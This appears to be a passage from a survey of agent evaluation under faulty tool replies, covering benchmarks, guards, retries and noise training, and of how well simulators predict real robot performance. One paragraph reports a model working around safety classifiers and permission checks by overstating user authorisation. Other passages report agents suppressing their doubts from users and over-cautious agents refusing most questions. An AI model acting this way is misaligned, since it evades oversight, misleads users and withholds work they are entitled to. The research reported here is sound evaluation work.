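Random placement probably reduced the harm further. A random fault may hit a call that makes no difference to the result, while Wang and colleagues tuned their noise to disrupt a capable agent. The harness and its instructions can also affect results. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark and warn that others could give different results. In ToolMaze, changing only the instructions moved one of Sonnet's scores by 26 points.

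The scoring formula has a smaller effect. Rabanser and colleagues divide the accuracy with faults by the clean accuracy and record any ratio above 1 as 1. This cap can only lower scores, so it doesn't explain why they are high. But seven of the 13 agents score 1.00, and the cap hides any differences among them. It also hides any ratios above 1, which would help show how much the results vary by chance. With 26 tasks, that variation could be substantial.

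Even after these adjustments, the results differ on how much format changes harm agents. When Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields and changed the format of dates and times, nine of the 13 agents showed no drop in performance. In ToolRobustBench, similar changes to the structure of replies reduced success to 46%. This is probably because Zheng and colleagues require the agent to return the exact expected result, whereas τ-bench mainly checks the final state of a database. An agent that understands a rearranged reply but reports it in the wrong form could fail ToolRobustBench and still pass τ-bench.

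The Princeton study is good evidence that occasional outages do little harm when software retries failed calls automatically. It provides almost no evidence about silent errors, where a tool returns a wrong value without reporting a failure. A company whose harness already retries failed calls would learn more from a test that includes such errors.

### Tasks that nobody could solve

A fault can make a task harder than its designers intended. Zheng and colleagues checked for this in the hardest type of corruption in their benchmark, which removes information from replies. A person read 60 of the corrupted replies and judged whether the original answer could still be recovered.

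| Severity | Recoverable by a person, at least in part | Solved by at least one of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 of 20 | 23 of 48 |
| Medium | 14 of 20 | 25 of 48 |
| Heavy | 7 of 20 | 1 of 48 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the failures don't come from systematically unrecoverable tasks. That is reasonable for the light cases, where the models clearly did worse than a person could, but hard to accept for the heavy ones, since the person couldn't recover even part of the answer in 13 of the 20. The paper also compares the overall human figure of 68.3% with the best model's success rate of 27.8%. The human figure includes partial answers, while the model's counts only complete ones, so the true difference is probably smaller.

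The main result holds even without these cases. Missing information is one of four equally weighted kinds of corrupted reply in the benchmark. Leaving it out raises average success on corrupted replies from 45.5% to about 56%, still far below the clean score of 97.9%.

Instructions can also prevent an agent from succeeding. In a quarter of ToolMaze's tasks, the only correct response to a permanent fault is to stop and report it, but the standard instructions tell the agent to complete every part of the task and don't mention that stopping can count as success. An agent that follows them might keep trying and fail. The version with the warning tells the agent to stop if no available approach works, so some of the improvement on permanent faults may come from that permission rather than from better detection. The lack of permission to stop can't explain why Sonnet completed so few tasks with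 silent, transient errors, because a second call always works when the fault is transient.

### Evidence the agent never saw

Even when a task is solvable, a failure can have more than one cause. Suppose the invoice agent updates a supplier's address and the tool reports success, but the database never stores the change. If the agent then tells an employee that the address is up to date, it may have checked the record and ignored the old address, or it may never have checked. Both cases look the same in a report that only counts false statements.

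*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each happens. It corrupted shop and airline tasks from τ-bench in four ways and recorded 1,191 runs with five models. It ran a corrupted task only if the same model had first solved the clean version, and it accepted a fault only if the agent could have used its ordinary tools to find evidence against the false information before using it.

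An observation counted as evidence only if it concerned the same record and request as the corrupted reply, came from a source at least as authoritative, and was unaffected by the corruption. It also had to be enough to contradict the false value, given what the agent already knew. The evidence arrived in time if the step at which it reached the agent (T_E) came before the step at which the agent first used the affected fact (T_S).

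The table covers the first run of each task and model. A run counts as adoption if the agent treated the false value as true in a message or an action.

| Fault | Where the evidence appears | Evidence in time | Fault adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return flight dated before the outbound flight | The same reply | 149 of 149 runs | 149 of 149 |
| Wrong type of payment | The same reply | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
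| Wrong option for an ordered item | The product's record | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58 |
| Update reported as successful but never stored | A later look at the reservation | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

The third row has fewer runs in its last column because He and colleagues left out control cases and runs they couldn't classify.

The lost update shows why timing matters. Agents adopted the false "success" in 101 of 141 runs, or 72%. In 57 of those 101 runs, they never saw the unchanged reservation, and in another 27 they saw it only after they had first relied on the update. The 72% rate therefore overstates how often agents ignored evidence. They adopted the fault in 30% of the runs where they saw the evidence in time (17 of 57), and in all 84 runs where they saw it late or not at all.

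GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it in 30 runs and adopted the fault every time. This is still a failure, because DeepSeek could have looked, but the remedy would be to make the agent check the reservation rather than to change how it handles contrary evidence.

Small details of the interface affected whether agents checked their updates. In a paired experiment with 115 cases, He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back after an update. The number of runs in which agents read it back fell from 61 to 18, and adoption rose from 76 to all 115. Two teams could therefore inject the same fault into the same tasks and report very different adoption rates because their interfaces differed by a line of text.

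But agents can miss an error even when they have the evidence to detect it. In the first row of the table, the reply that contained the false return date also contained the date of the outbound flight. The return date was before the outbound date, yet every agent adopted it in every run.

An agent's beliefs at the end of a run are also a poor guide to what it did earlier. In 26 of the 27 runs where evidence of the lost update arrived late, the agent no longer endorsed the false claim at the end, but it had already acted on the claim or repeated it to the customer. In 14 of the 17 runs where the evidence came in time but the agent adopted the false claim anyway, it still endorsed the claim at the end.

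Finding the step at which an agent first relies on a fault takes careful work. Three reviewers separately labelled a sample of 120 runs, and a fourth settled disagreements. The automatic measurements by He and colleagues matched the final labels on adoption in 111 of the 120 runs. General-purpose tools for analysing an agent's record could detect adoption but did not reliably locate the step where it began.

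### What a fault-injection report should contain

A reader who wants to use a fault-injection result needs to know at least the following:

- **The clean score on the same tasks**, with the number of tasks and repeated runs. The report should also give the scores themselves, without a cap, so that the reader can calculate both the points lost and the share kept.
- **The results for each kind of fault**, with an example of an altered reply. An average over timeouts and false account numbers describes neither.
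- **How the tester chose the faults**: at random, by plan or by tuning them against a particular agent.
- **How many runs contained a fault that reached the agent**, after any automatic retries. Runs without one dilute the loss.
- **How the tester checked that each task was solvable**, using only the information and tools available to the agent. If stopping is the right response to some faults, the report should say whether the agent knew that stopping was allowed.
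- **The harness, its step limit and the full instructions**, including any warning about unreliable tools.
- **How often the agent adopted the fault**, divided into runs where it had contrary evidence in time, received it too late or never saw it.
- **Whether the agent repaired the damage**, such as a wrong payment or a false message, as well as whether it gave the right answer in the end.

For the invoice agent, a tester might take 400 invoices that the agent handles correctly with clean inputs and change one digit of the account number in the first supplier lookup. A second lookup would return the true number. Suppose the altered record reaches the agent in 390 runs and the agent pays the wrong account in 117 of them, or 30%. In 90 of those 117 runs, the agent never looked the supplier up again. In the other 27, it did a second lookup and received the true number before paying the wrong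 account. A rule requiring a second lookup before payment might prevent many of the 90 errors, but not the other 27.

The tester put a fault in every run, so the 30% doesn't predict how often the agent will pay the wrong account. If the real lookup returns a wrong account number for one invoice in 200, and these errors are as hard to notice as the injected ones, the agent would send about 15 in every 10,000 payments to the wrong account.

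## Why agents act on wrong information

Suppose text recognition misreads a supplier's account number on an invoice. The invoice agent has to notice that the number may be wrong, look for evidence such as the supplier's record, and use it to pay the right account. If it can't find any evidence, it has to report that it doesn't know the right number and leave the payment to a person.

A wrong payment alone doesn't reveal which of these four abilities the agent lacked, but the remedy depends on which one it was. A warning may help an agent that noticed nothing wrong, but it does little for one that already doubts the number and pays anyway.

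### Wrong results that replace right answers

An agent that accepts a false search result about an unfamiliar subject may have had no way to know it was false. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* therefore also examines questions a model can answer correctly without any tool. The researchers gave 14 models three tools: web search for 418 factual questions, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran the agent's code for 300 arithmetic problems.

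They then corrupted the replies. In the search results, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. In each summary, they changed one main claim. In the arithmetic test, they multiplied or divided every number in the program's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems. The last column of the table covers only the items a model got right in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

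| Tool | Correct without the tool (%) | Adopted the wrong value, all items (%) | Adopted it on items the model could answer alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Summaries by a second model | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code for arithmetic | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and the open-weight models GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B solved 85–94% of the arithmetic problems on their own, but adopted the wrong result on 49–60% of the problems they could solve. The rate was 7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 5% for Muse Glimmer.

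Recovery was difficult in the arithmetic test because the agent had instructions to use the program, and running the code again gave the same wrong number. But an agent could have exposed the fault by printing a number it already knew, because that number would have come out wrong too.

Agents noticed some implausible results. On problems they could solve alone, they adopted 51% of the wrong results that kept the right sign and 15.5% of those that reversed it. Six of the models adopted 40% of wrong numbers that came from a tool they had called, but only 2% when the same numbers appeared in the user's message. The two conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether the model had a tool at all. For search results, adoption was about the same in both conditions.

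Larger models usually resisted wrong information better, but not with every tool. The table compares small and large models from the same families on items each model could answer on its own.

| Models, smaller → larger | Search (%) | Summaries (%) | Arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12B → 31B | 69.8 → 48.6 | 49.0 → 14.1 | 14.9 → 14.9 |
| Qwen3, 30B → 235B | 75.2 → 66.4 | 21.5 → 21.4 | 52.2 → 34.0 |
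| GPT-OSS, 20B → 120B | 74.9 → 69.6 | 33.0 → 14.4 | 55.5 → 59.2 |

Each model's figure covers a different set of items, so small differences between models mean little. In a separate search test with 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer on 33–40% of the questions they had answered correctly without search. These rates are lower than the average of 56% for the 14 models, but the sample is small, and the plausible range for Sonnet 5 is 14% to 55%.

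### Doubts that don't reach the user

Some of these agents noticed the problem. In runs where Qwen3-235B adopted a wrong arithmetic result, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 96% of the time and the correct value 64% of the time, but only 7% of the final answers warned the user. The 96% may overstate how often the model was suspicious, since it includes remarks about rounding and formatting. The 64% is stronger evidence, because in those runs the model wrote down the right answer and then reported the wrong one.

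Across the search and arithmetic tests, agents that adopted a wrong value warned the user in 4.2% of their answers. More than half of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to invent inputs or to claim falsely that it has finished a task. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

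OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. A missing fact is easier to notice than a false one, so this behavior is weak evidence of how the model would handle a misread invoice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in its discussion of alignment tests, that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

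A company can't tell from a comparison with earlier models how often the current one would invent a result when a tool breaks. That rate probably depends on the kind of failure. Dip and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sethi and others that found agents invent values mainly when nothing signals that the tool has failed.

### Checks that agents skip

An agent may have a way to check a result and not use it. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave agents 31 maths problems and falsified at most one tool reply per run. They compared an agent with no checking step with three others. Two could choose to call a checker, either a fresh copy of the model or a different mathematical method. The harness prompted the third to reconsider its first answer.

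| Checking step | Claude Haiku 4.5, correct (%) | Claude Sonnet 5, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 81.5 |
| Optional, fresh copy of the model | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| Optional, different method | 79.3 | 84.6 |
| Required reconsideration | 100 | 100 |

The agents called the fresh copy in only 7 of 54 runs and the different method in 19 of 55. When they called either checker, the final answer was right in 25 of 26 runs, so their main weakness was that they seldom called one. But they may have done so mostly when the error was easy to see.

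The perfect scores come from an easy test. Many of the problems could be solved mentally, and the fault affected only one call. In 11 of the 55 runs where the agent was required to reconsider, it repeated the same call and received the true value. Repeating the call would not have helped if the fault had persisted.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested both situations. Agents answered questions about small tables, such as which shop had the highest revenue. The tool might attach the right amount to the wrong shop. The table stayed correct, so the agent could still look at the original rows. In tests of a GPT model with three harnesses, false replies lowered success on 118 tasks by 26–39 percentage points.

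Tao and Yin recorded separately whether the agent mentioned a problem, whether it sought fresh evidence and which answer it finally gave. On 34 numerical tasks with one of the harnesses, GPT-5.4 Mini adopted the false answer without any sign of doubt or checking in 79% of the runs where a false reply reached it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 26% of such runs.

When only one reply was false, running the task a second time helped, even without an instruction to check anything. When the tool kept giving false replies, agents sometimes checked and still adopted the wrong answer. The number of checks an agent makes is therefore a poor measure of its caution. For example, an invoice agent gains no new evidence by reading the same faulty text twice.

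### When a tool is worse than no tool

An agent that receives a false reply can also ignore the tool and use what it already knows. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, June 2026) measured whether agents do so. The agent had the same instructions, actions and number of steps in every test. Only the tool's replies changed, and they were either correct, without evidence, or consistently wrong.

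| Task | Model | Correct replies | No evidence | Wrong replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts (F1) | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Questions that need several facts (F1) | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact-checking (% correct) | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Maths with a calculator (% correct) | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, the agent did worse with wrong replies than with no evidence. Comparing only the first and last columns would show that wrong replies do harm, but not that the agent would have been better off without the tool.

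In the question-answering test, most of the tool's wrong replies were paragraphs from pages the agent hadn't requested. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps, so it probably lost many points by continuing to search rather than by relying on false information. It could score 52.7 without any evidence, but it didn't stop using the tool and answer from memory.

Qwen2.5-7B's score fell much less when only the first search returned a wrong reply (39.1) than when every search returned a wrong reply on a related topic (9.5).

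Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter that repeated each query and rejected inconsistent replies. For Qwen2.5-7B with frequent corruption, the filter rejected nearly all the bad replies, but the agent's score improved only a little. For Llama-3.1-8B, the filter made results worse. That model scored only 2.9 with no evidence, so it could rarely answer correctly once the filter had removed a reply. All of these models are old, and a current model would know more of the answers, but few models would know a particular supplier's account number without looking it up.

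### A count check that needs no right answer

Dip and colleagues found silent errors in 11 of 15 public research services and built a harness called SilentGuard to catch them. Its main check applies to questions about how many records match a set of conditions. It tests whether the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't equals the total.

Suppose a company has 20 unpaid invoices, 8 of them from a supplier called Acme. When the agent queries the number of unpaid Acme invoices, the harness also queries the number from other suppliers and the total.

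| What the service does | Acme | Not Acme | All unpaid | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 8 | 12 | 20 | Passes, since 8 + 12 = 20 |
| Ignores the supplier filter | 20 | 20 | 20 | Fails, since 20 + 20 is not 20 |
| Counts 3 invoices from "Acme Tools" as Acme | 11 | 9 | 20 | Passes, although 11 is wrong |
| Leaves out an invoice with no supplier recorded | 8 | 11 | 20 | Fails, although 8 is right |

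The check requires only two more queries for each condition, and it works without knowing the right answer. It can't detect an error that affects both counts consistently, as the third row shows. The last row shows how a gap in the data can cause a false alarm.

If the check fails twice, SilentGuard withholds the number and accepts only a count that has passed the check. After rejecting two unchecked counts from the agent, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

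### Warning the agent or withholding the number

Dip and colleagues compared ways of using the check by asking seven open-weight models how many of 400 catalogue records matched two or three conditions. The service returned only counts, so the agents couldn't inspect the records. Each fault recurred on every call. The table gives percentages of runs.

| What the harness does | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct when there is no fault |
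|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 84.9 |
| Warns the agent | 70.1 | – | – | 86.3 |
| Warns the agent and allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 5.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 |
| Withholds the number (SilentGuard) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 95.8 | 84.9 |

The warning hardly reduced the number of wrong answers, although the agents noticed it. Their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on clean runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The agents had evidence that the number was wrong but reported it anyway. When the instructions allowed them to say that they didn't know, most did.

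With a general caution and permission to abstain but no evidence, agents still got 73.3% of answers wrong. In another test, a separate model judged each reply, and the harness blocked those the judge rejected. The share of wrong answers was 70.8% when the judge couldn't see the results of the extra queries and 6.1% when it could.

Even when the models were warned and allowed to abstain, one gave wrong answers 59% of the time, while another gave none. When the number was withheld, none of the seven models was wrong more than 4% of the time. The three GPT-5.6 models also differed in how they responded to a warning.

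| Model | No guard, wrong (%) | Warning, wrong (%) | Warning and permission, wrong (%) | Number withheld, wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3 | 53.9 | 35.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0 | 63.2 | 45.1 | 1.4 |

Without a guard, Sol adopted more wrong counts than any other model, but it also made the best use of a warning. How readily a model accepts tool output is therefore a poor predictor of how it will respond to evidence that the output is wrong.

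### What withholding costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. In runs with a fault, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4% because the harness also withheld some correct numbers.

Whether SilentGuard is worth using depends on how common faults are. Dip and colleagues calculated results for a mix of runs in which a quarter contain a fault. Unguarded agents would answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67%, with 3.3% wrong. Per 100 tasks, that means about 20 fewer wrong answers, 3 fewer right ones, and 23 more unanswered tasks for a person to handle. This is probably worthwhile for payments but may not be for a rough count of search results.

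The 1.7% applies only to faults the count check was designed to detect. Dip and colleagues later wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on 216 tasks without a model. They also tested a version that tries to repair a bad count by calculating it another way.

| Harness | Wrong | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 132 | 84 | 0 |
| SilentGuard | 53 | 41 | 122 |
| Automatic repair | 102 | 79 | 35 |

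All of SilentGuard's 53 wrong answers came from faults that left the sum correct. Automatic repair produced more correct answers but also marked 49 wrong ones as verified, which could make people less likely to question them.

A guard can do better than abstain if it gives the agent an error to correct. In a test on nine real public services, agents received documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard compared each request with the service's published list of filters and rejected unknown names, which turned a silent error into an explicit one that the agents could often fix. Wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. The count check contributed almost nothing to this improvement.

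### Pointing to another tool

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) suggest where the agent could go next but leave the decision to it. They cite a production system that stored an error page as ordinary content, and an agent then wrote a confident analysis of it. People reading the output were the first to catch 70% of that system's silent failures.

One monitor learns rules from clean runs, for example that a price is always positive or that one number in a reply is always the same linear function of another. When a reply breaks a rule, the monitor passes it to the agent with a note that names the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could use. On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, four models completed 10.9% without the monitor and 28.1% with it.

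The list of tools produced the improvement. Without it, the note had no measurable effect, and restoring it raised completion by 11.4 points. Naming the broken rule worked no measurably better than a general caution. In ToolBench-X, descriptions of the fault recovered most of the lost success, but the people who wrote them knew exactly what was wrong. In ToolMaze, the agents seem to have struggled mainly to find better evidence.

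The same method helped little in Dip and colleagues' counting tasks, where 72.2% of answers were still wrong. Its rules flagged only 3.5% of faulty runs, because a wrong count is usually still a positive whole number. When Panthi and Abdelfattah tried faults based on real incidents, the monitor detected about 46%. In one set of runs, it caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text. For example, it would probably catch a negative invoice total but miss a wrong digit in an account number.

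### Retrying

The simplest remedy is to repeat the call. In Dip and colleagues' tests, a harness that sent every call twice and used the second reply completed 60.4% of ToolMaze tasks with one-off silent faults, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. In the counting tasks, where faults persisted, retrying left 74.4% of answers wrong, no better than no guard.

Retrying is a good default for brief faults because it doesn't require the agent to notice anything. However, two matching replies look like confirmation even when both come from the same broken filter. A harness should limit retries to calls that are safe to repeat, such as lookups.

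### Training with faulty tools

Developers can also train agents on faulty tool replies. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. They began with clean tasks, then added vague or contradictory user requests and faulty tool replies to some attempts. Whenever a model did nearly as well with this noise as without it, the training program made the noise harder and more frequent, up to half of all attempts.

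The table gives average success for the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on food-delivery tasks.

| Training | Success with noise (%) | Success without noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| Clean tasks only | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Noise in some attempts, gradually increased | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Adding noise gradually helped most when the test was also noisy, and it slightly improved results on clean tests. Adding noise to every attempt was worse than adding none, perhaps because the model succeeded too rarely to learn from its successes.

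The test used almost the same kinds of noise as the training, and several of the researchers had also worked on the benchmark, AgentNoiseBench. The gains may therefore be smaller for unfamiliar faults. The training also mixed faulty tools with unclear requests, so it is unclear how much the faulty tools contributed to the gains.

The overreliance researchers had less success. They rewarded three open-weight models for answering search questions correctly, whether the search results were true or false. Adoption of false answers fell by 2.5 points for one model and rose by 0.9 and 2.5 points for the others. Training the models to prefer resisting a false result reduced adoption in all three, by at most 4.7 points. Every search in that test repeated the same false answer, so an agent had little to rely on except its own knowledge. In Chen and colleagues' tasks, an agent could more often work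 around the fault.

### The cost of false alarms

Any guard will sometimes reject good information, and when faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones. In Dip and colleagues' test, when the judge was given the results of the count check, it flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of clean ones. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 runs contained a fault, the judge would raise about 82 correct alarms and 1,376 false ones.

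The count check itself should raise fewer false alarms. It held on all 25 queries the team sent to live services, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 11%.

Making an agent more suspicious can do even more harm. When Dip and colleagues told the GPT-5.6 models to run the count check themselves, wrong answers under faults fell to 4.5%, but correct answers on clean tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. The models apparently began refusing most questions. A milder instruction did less harm in the overreliance study. Telling models to compare search results with their own knowledge reduced their adoption of false answers from 75.4% to 67.6%, while their accuracy with true results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

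A monitor that only gives advice can also do harm. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran 114 pairs of trials on clean tasks, one with their monitor and one without. Agents completed 74 tasks in each condition, but five succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it. The true average effect on clean tasks could plausibly be anything from a loss of 5.26 percentage points to a gain of the same size.

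On tasks with faults, the lowest plausible gain was 11.25 points. If both pessimistic figures were right and a share p of tasks contained faults, the monitor would help overall only if

11.25p > 5.26(1 − p)

which requires faults in about 32% of tasks. On the central estimates, it would help at any fault rate above zero. A company whose tools seldom fail would therefore need a much larger test on clean tasks to know whether the monitor does more good than harm.

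## How realistic a test needs to be

No test fully reproduces the conditions of use. How closely it does so is its fidelity. Judging fidelity feature by feature is useful because a test can be realistic in one respect and crude in another. The table lists six features of a test for the invoice agent.

| Feature | Low fidelity | High fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Typed text in a standard layout | Scans of real invoices, with stamps and creases |
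| Timing | Every record is up to date | The supplier database updates overnight, so some records are stale |
| Types of error | Timeouts only | Timeouts and plausible wrong digits |
| Error rates | A fault in every task | Faults as often as in the company's own records |
| Dependence between errors | Misreads fall at random | One supplier's faint printing causes misreads on all its invoices |
| Consequences | A wrong payment lowers the score | A wrong payment leaves the account, and the unpaid supplier complains |

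Predictive validity is how well test scores forecast systems' results or ranking in real use. A test can look realistic and still predict badly if it leaves out the one feature that separates good agents from bad ones. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) argue in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that researchers should judge a simulator mainly by how well it predicts and only secondarily by its realism.

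### Measuring how well a test predicts

To measure predictive validity, a researcher runs the same systems in the test and in real use, then compares the two sets of scores. The most common measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, compares only how the two sets of scores rank the systems.

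Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out weaknesses in both. The Pearson correlation can swing widely when the systems perform about equally well, and a rank correlation treats a swap between two near-equals like a swap between a good system and a poor one. They propose the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If the test puts systems i and j in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real scores, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, and otherwise it is zero. MMRV takes the worst violation for each system and averages over all N systems:

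MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

Suppose a company has real results for four invoice agents and three tests that might have predicted them. The figures are invented.

| | Real use | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (% correct) | 90 | 93 | 96 | 70 |
| Agent B | 88 | 95 | 82 | 68 |
| Agent C | 75 | 80 | 90 | 55 |
| Agent D | 60 | 62 | 70 | 40 |
| Pearson correlation | – | 0.99 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
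| Rank correlation | – | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| MMRV | – | 0.010 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Average error (points) | – | 4.25 | 9.25 | 20 |

Tests 1 and 2 each put one pair in the wrong order, so their rank correlations are equal. But Test 1 swaps A and B, which differ by two points in real use, while Test 2 swaps B and C, which differ by 13. Test 3 has a perfect correlation but scores every agent 20 points too low. It would help a company pick the best agent, but it would mislead one that needs at least 85% of invoices to be right, because it would rule out A and B.

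### Navigation: a robot that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation programs in a room with cardboard obstacles and in a simulated copy made from a 3D scan, using the same routes in both. At first they used nearly the same simulator settings as a 2019 research competition, and the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. Almost every program succeeded nearly all the time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

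Much of the trouble came from the simulated robot sliding along walls when it hit them, which the programs had learned to use to take shortcuts. The real robot stops when it touches something. The team switched off sliding, tried different amounts of random error in the robot's movements, and kept the settings that predicted best. The correlation rose to 0.844. On a measure that also rewards short paths, the simulator ranked five of 36 pairs of programs in the wrong order, down from nine.

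Making the simulator more realistic did not always improve its predictions. Real robots move imprecisely, but the simulator predicted best with no movement error, perhaps because the team's model of the error did not match this robot. Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same nine programs and room that produced the 0.844 figure, so it is probably a little high for new programs or rooms.

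Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Sim2Real* that less realistic simulation can be better for training. They trained navigation policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions, for a four-legged robot. The simple simulator just moved the robot to its next position, while the detailed ones calculated the forces on its legs 240 times a second. On the real robot, policies from the simple simulator succeeded in all 15 runs, compared with 40% and 67% of runs for policies from two detailed simulators.

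The simple simulator ran faster, so the policies got about ten times as much practice, and they could not learn behaviors that depended on inaccurate physics. Neither advantage makes a simple simulator a better test, because policies don't learn during a test. Truong and colleagues also expect skills such as handling objects with fingers to need detailed physics.

The two sets of policies trained with detailed physics ranked in the opposite order in simulated and real tests. One set succeeded in 60% of simulated runs and 40% of real ones, and the other in 20% of simulated runs and 67% of real ones. With 15 real runs each, the reversal could be due to chance.

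### Manipulation: matching control and appearance

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing robot-arm policies trained on real recordings. Across three kinds of task and six policies, success in simulation had an average correlation of 0.924 with real success, and the average MMRV was 0.056. An easier method, which measures how far a policy's actions differ from those in recorded demonstrations, had a correlation of only 0.308. This method doesn't carry out the policy's actions, so it can't measure the consequences of a small mistake.

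The team then made the simulation worse in controlled ways. Changing the settings that determine how the simulated arm responds to commands raised the MMRV for picking up a can from 0.031 to as much as 0.100. Changing the simulation's appearance had a less consistent effect. The table shows results for three policies opening and closing drawers.

| What matched the real scene | MMRV | Gap between simulated and real success (points) |
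|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.087 | 27.2 |
| Background | 0.087 | 19.8 |
| Background and drawer | 0.142 | 25.3 |
| Background, drawer and robot | 0.050 | 13.6 |

Adding a realistic drawer to a realistic background made the predictions worse until the robot was made realistic too. Li and colleagues suspect that an inconsistent scene confuses the policies more than a uniformly artificial one. With only three policies, swapping two in the ranking can change the MMRV a lot, but the last column shows the same pattern.

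Appearance also affects some policies more than others. Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulator's original arm colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one corrected version. To check whether this sensitivity also occurred outside simulation, the team wrapped the real arm in gift paper. Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than that of a policy that had performed well under colour changes in simulation.

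A test does not seem to need an exact copy of the scene. Li and colleagues gave most objects a uniform density and looked up typical friction values. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 using scenes that only approximate the real ones, and *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 between its simulator and 752 real attempts to pick up objects. Its results for opening and closing things are less certain because fewer real attempts were available.

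### Learned world models

Building a simulated scene by hand takes time, so since 2025 several teams have tested policies in a learned world model, a video generator that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after each action. In an early example, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), the model preserved the ranking of policies but had trouble showing realistic contact with objects.

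Google DeepMind ran a larger comparison in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), with eight policies, five tasks and more than 1,600 real trials. The world model ranked the policies accurately but understated how often they succeeded. It also correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would do the least harm, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the generated videos, and each episode lasted only eight seconds.

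Later papers also report close agreement. *ProWorld* (2026) predicts the robot's position as well as the camera views, and returns both to the policy. *Physical Canvas* (2026) tests the effect of adding information about the physical state to a world model's training. The model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) has an easier task because it receives actions recorded on real robots, so the policies never react to its errors. *PrimeSim* (2026) and *DreamTrue* (2026) use a conventional simulator, rather than real robots, as the reference.

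*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker agreement. It ran five policies on each of 20 simulated two-armed tasks and repeated the runs in seven world models.

| Source | Reference | What the correlation covers | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProWorld* | Real robots | Three policies, four tasks | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real robots | Six policies | 0.983 |
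| *Physical Canvas* | Real robots | Three policies, averaged over four tasks | 0.885 |
| *PrimeSim* | Simulator | Eight policies | 0.99 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulator | Five policies, averaged over 20 tasks | −0.307 to 0.597 |

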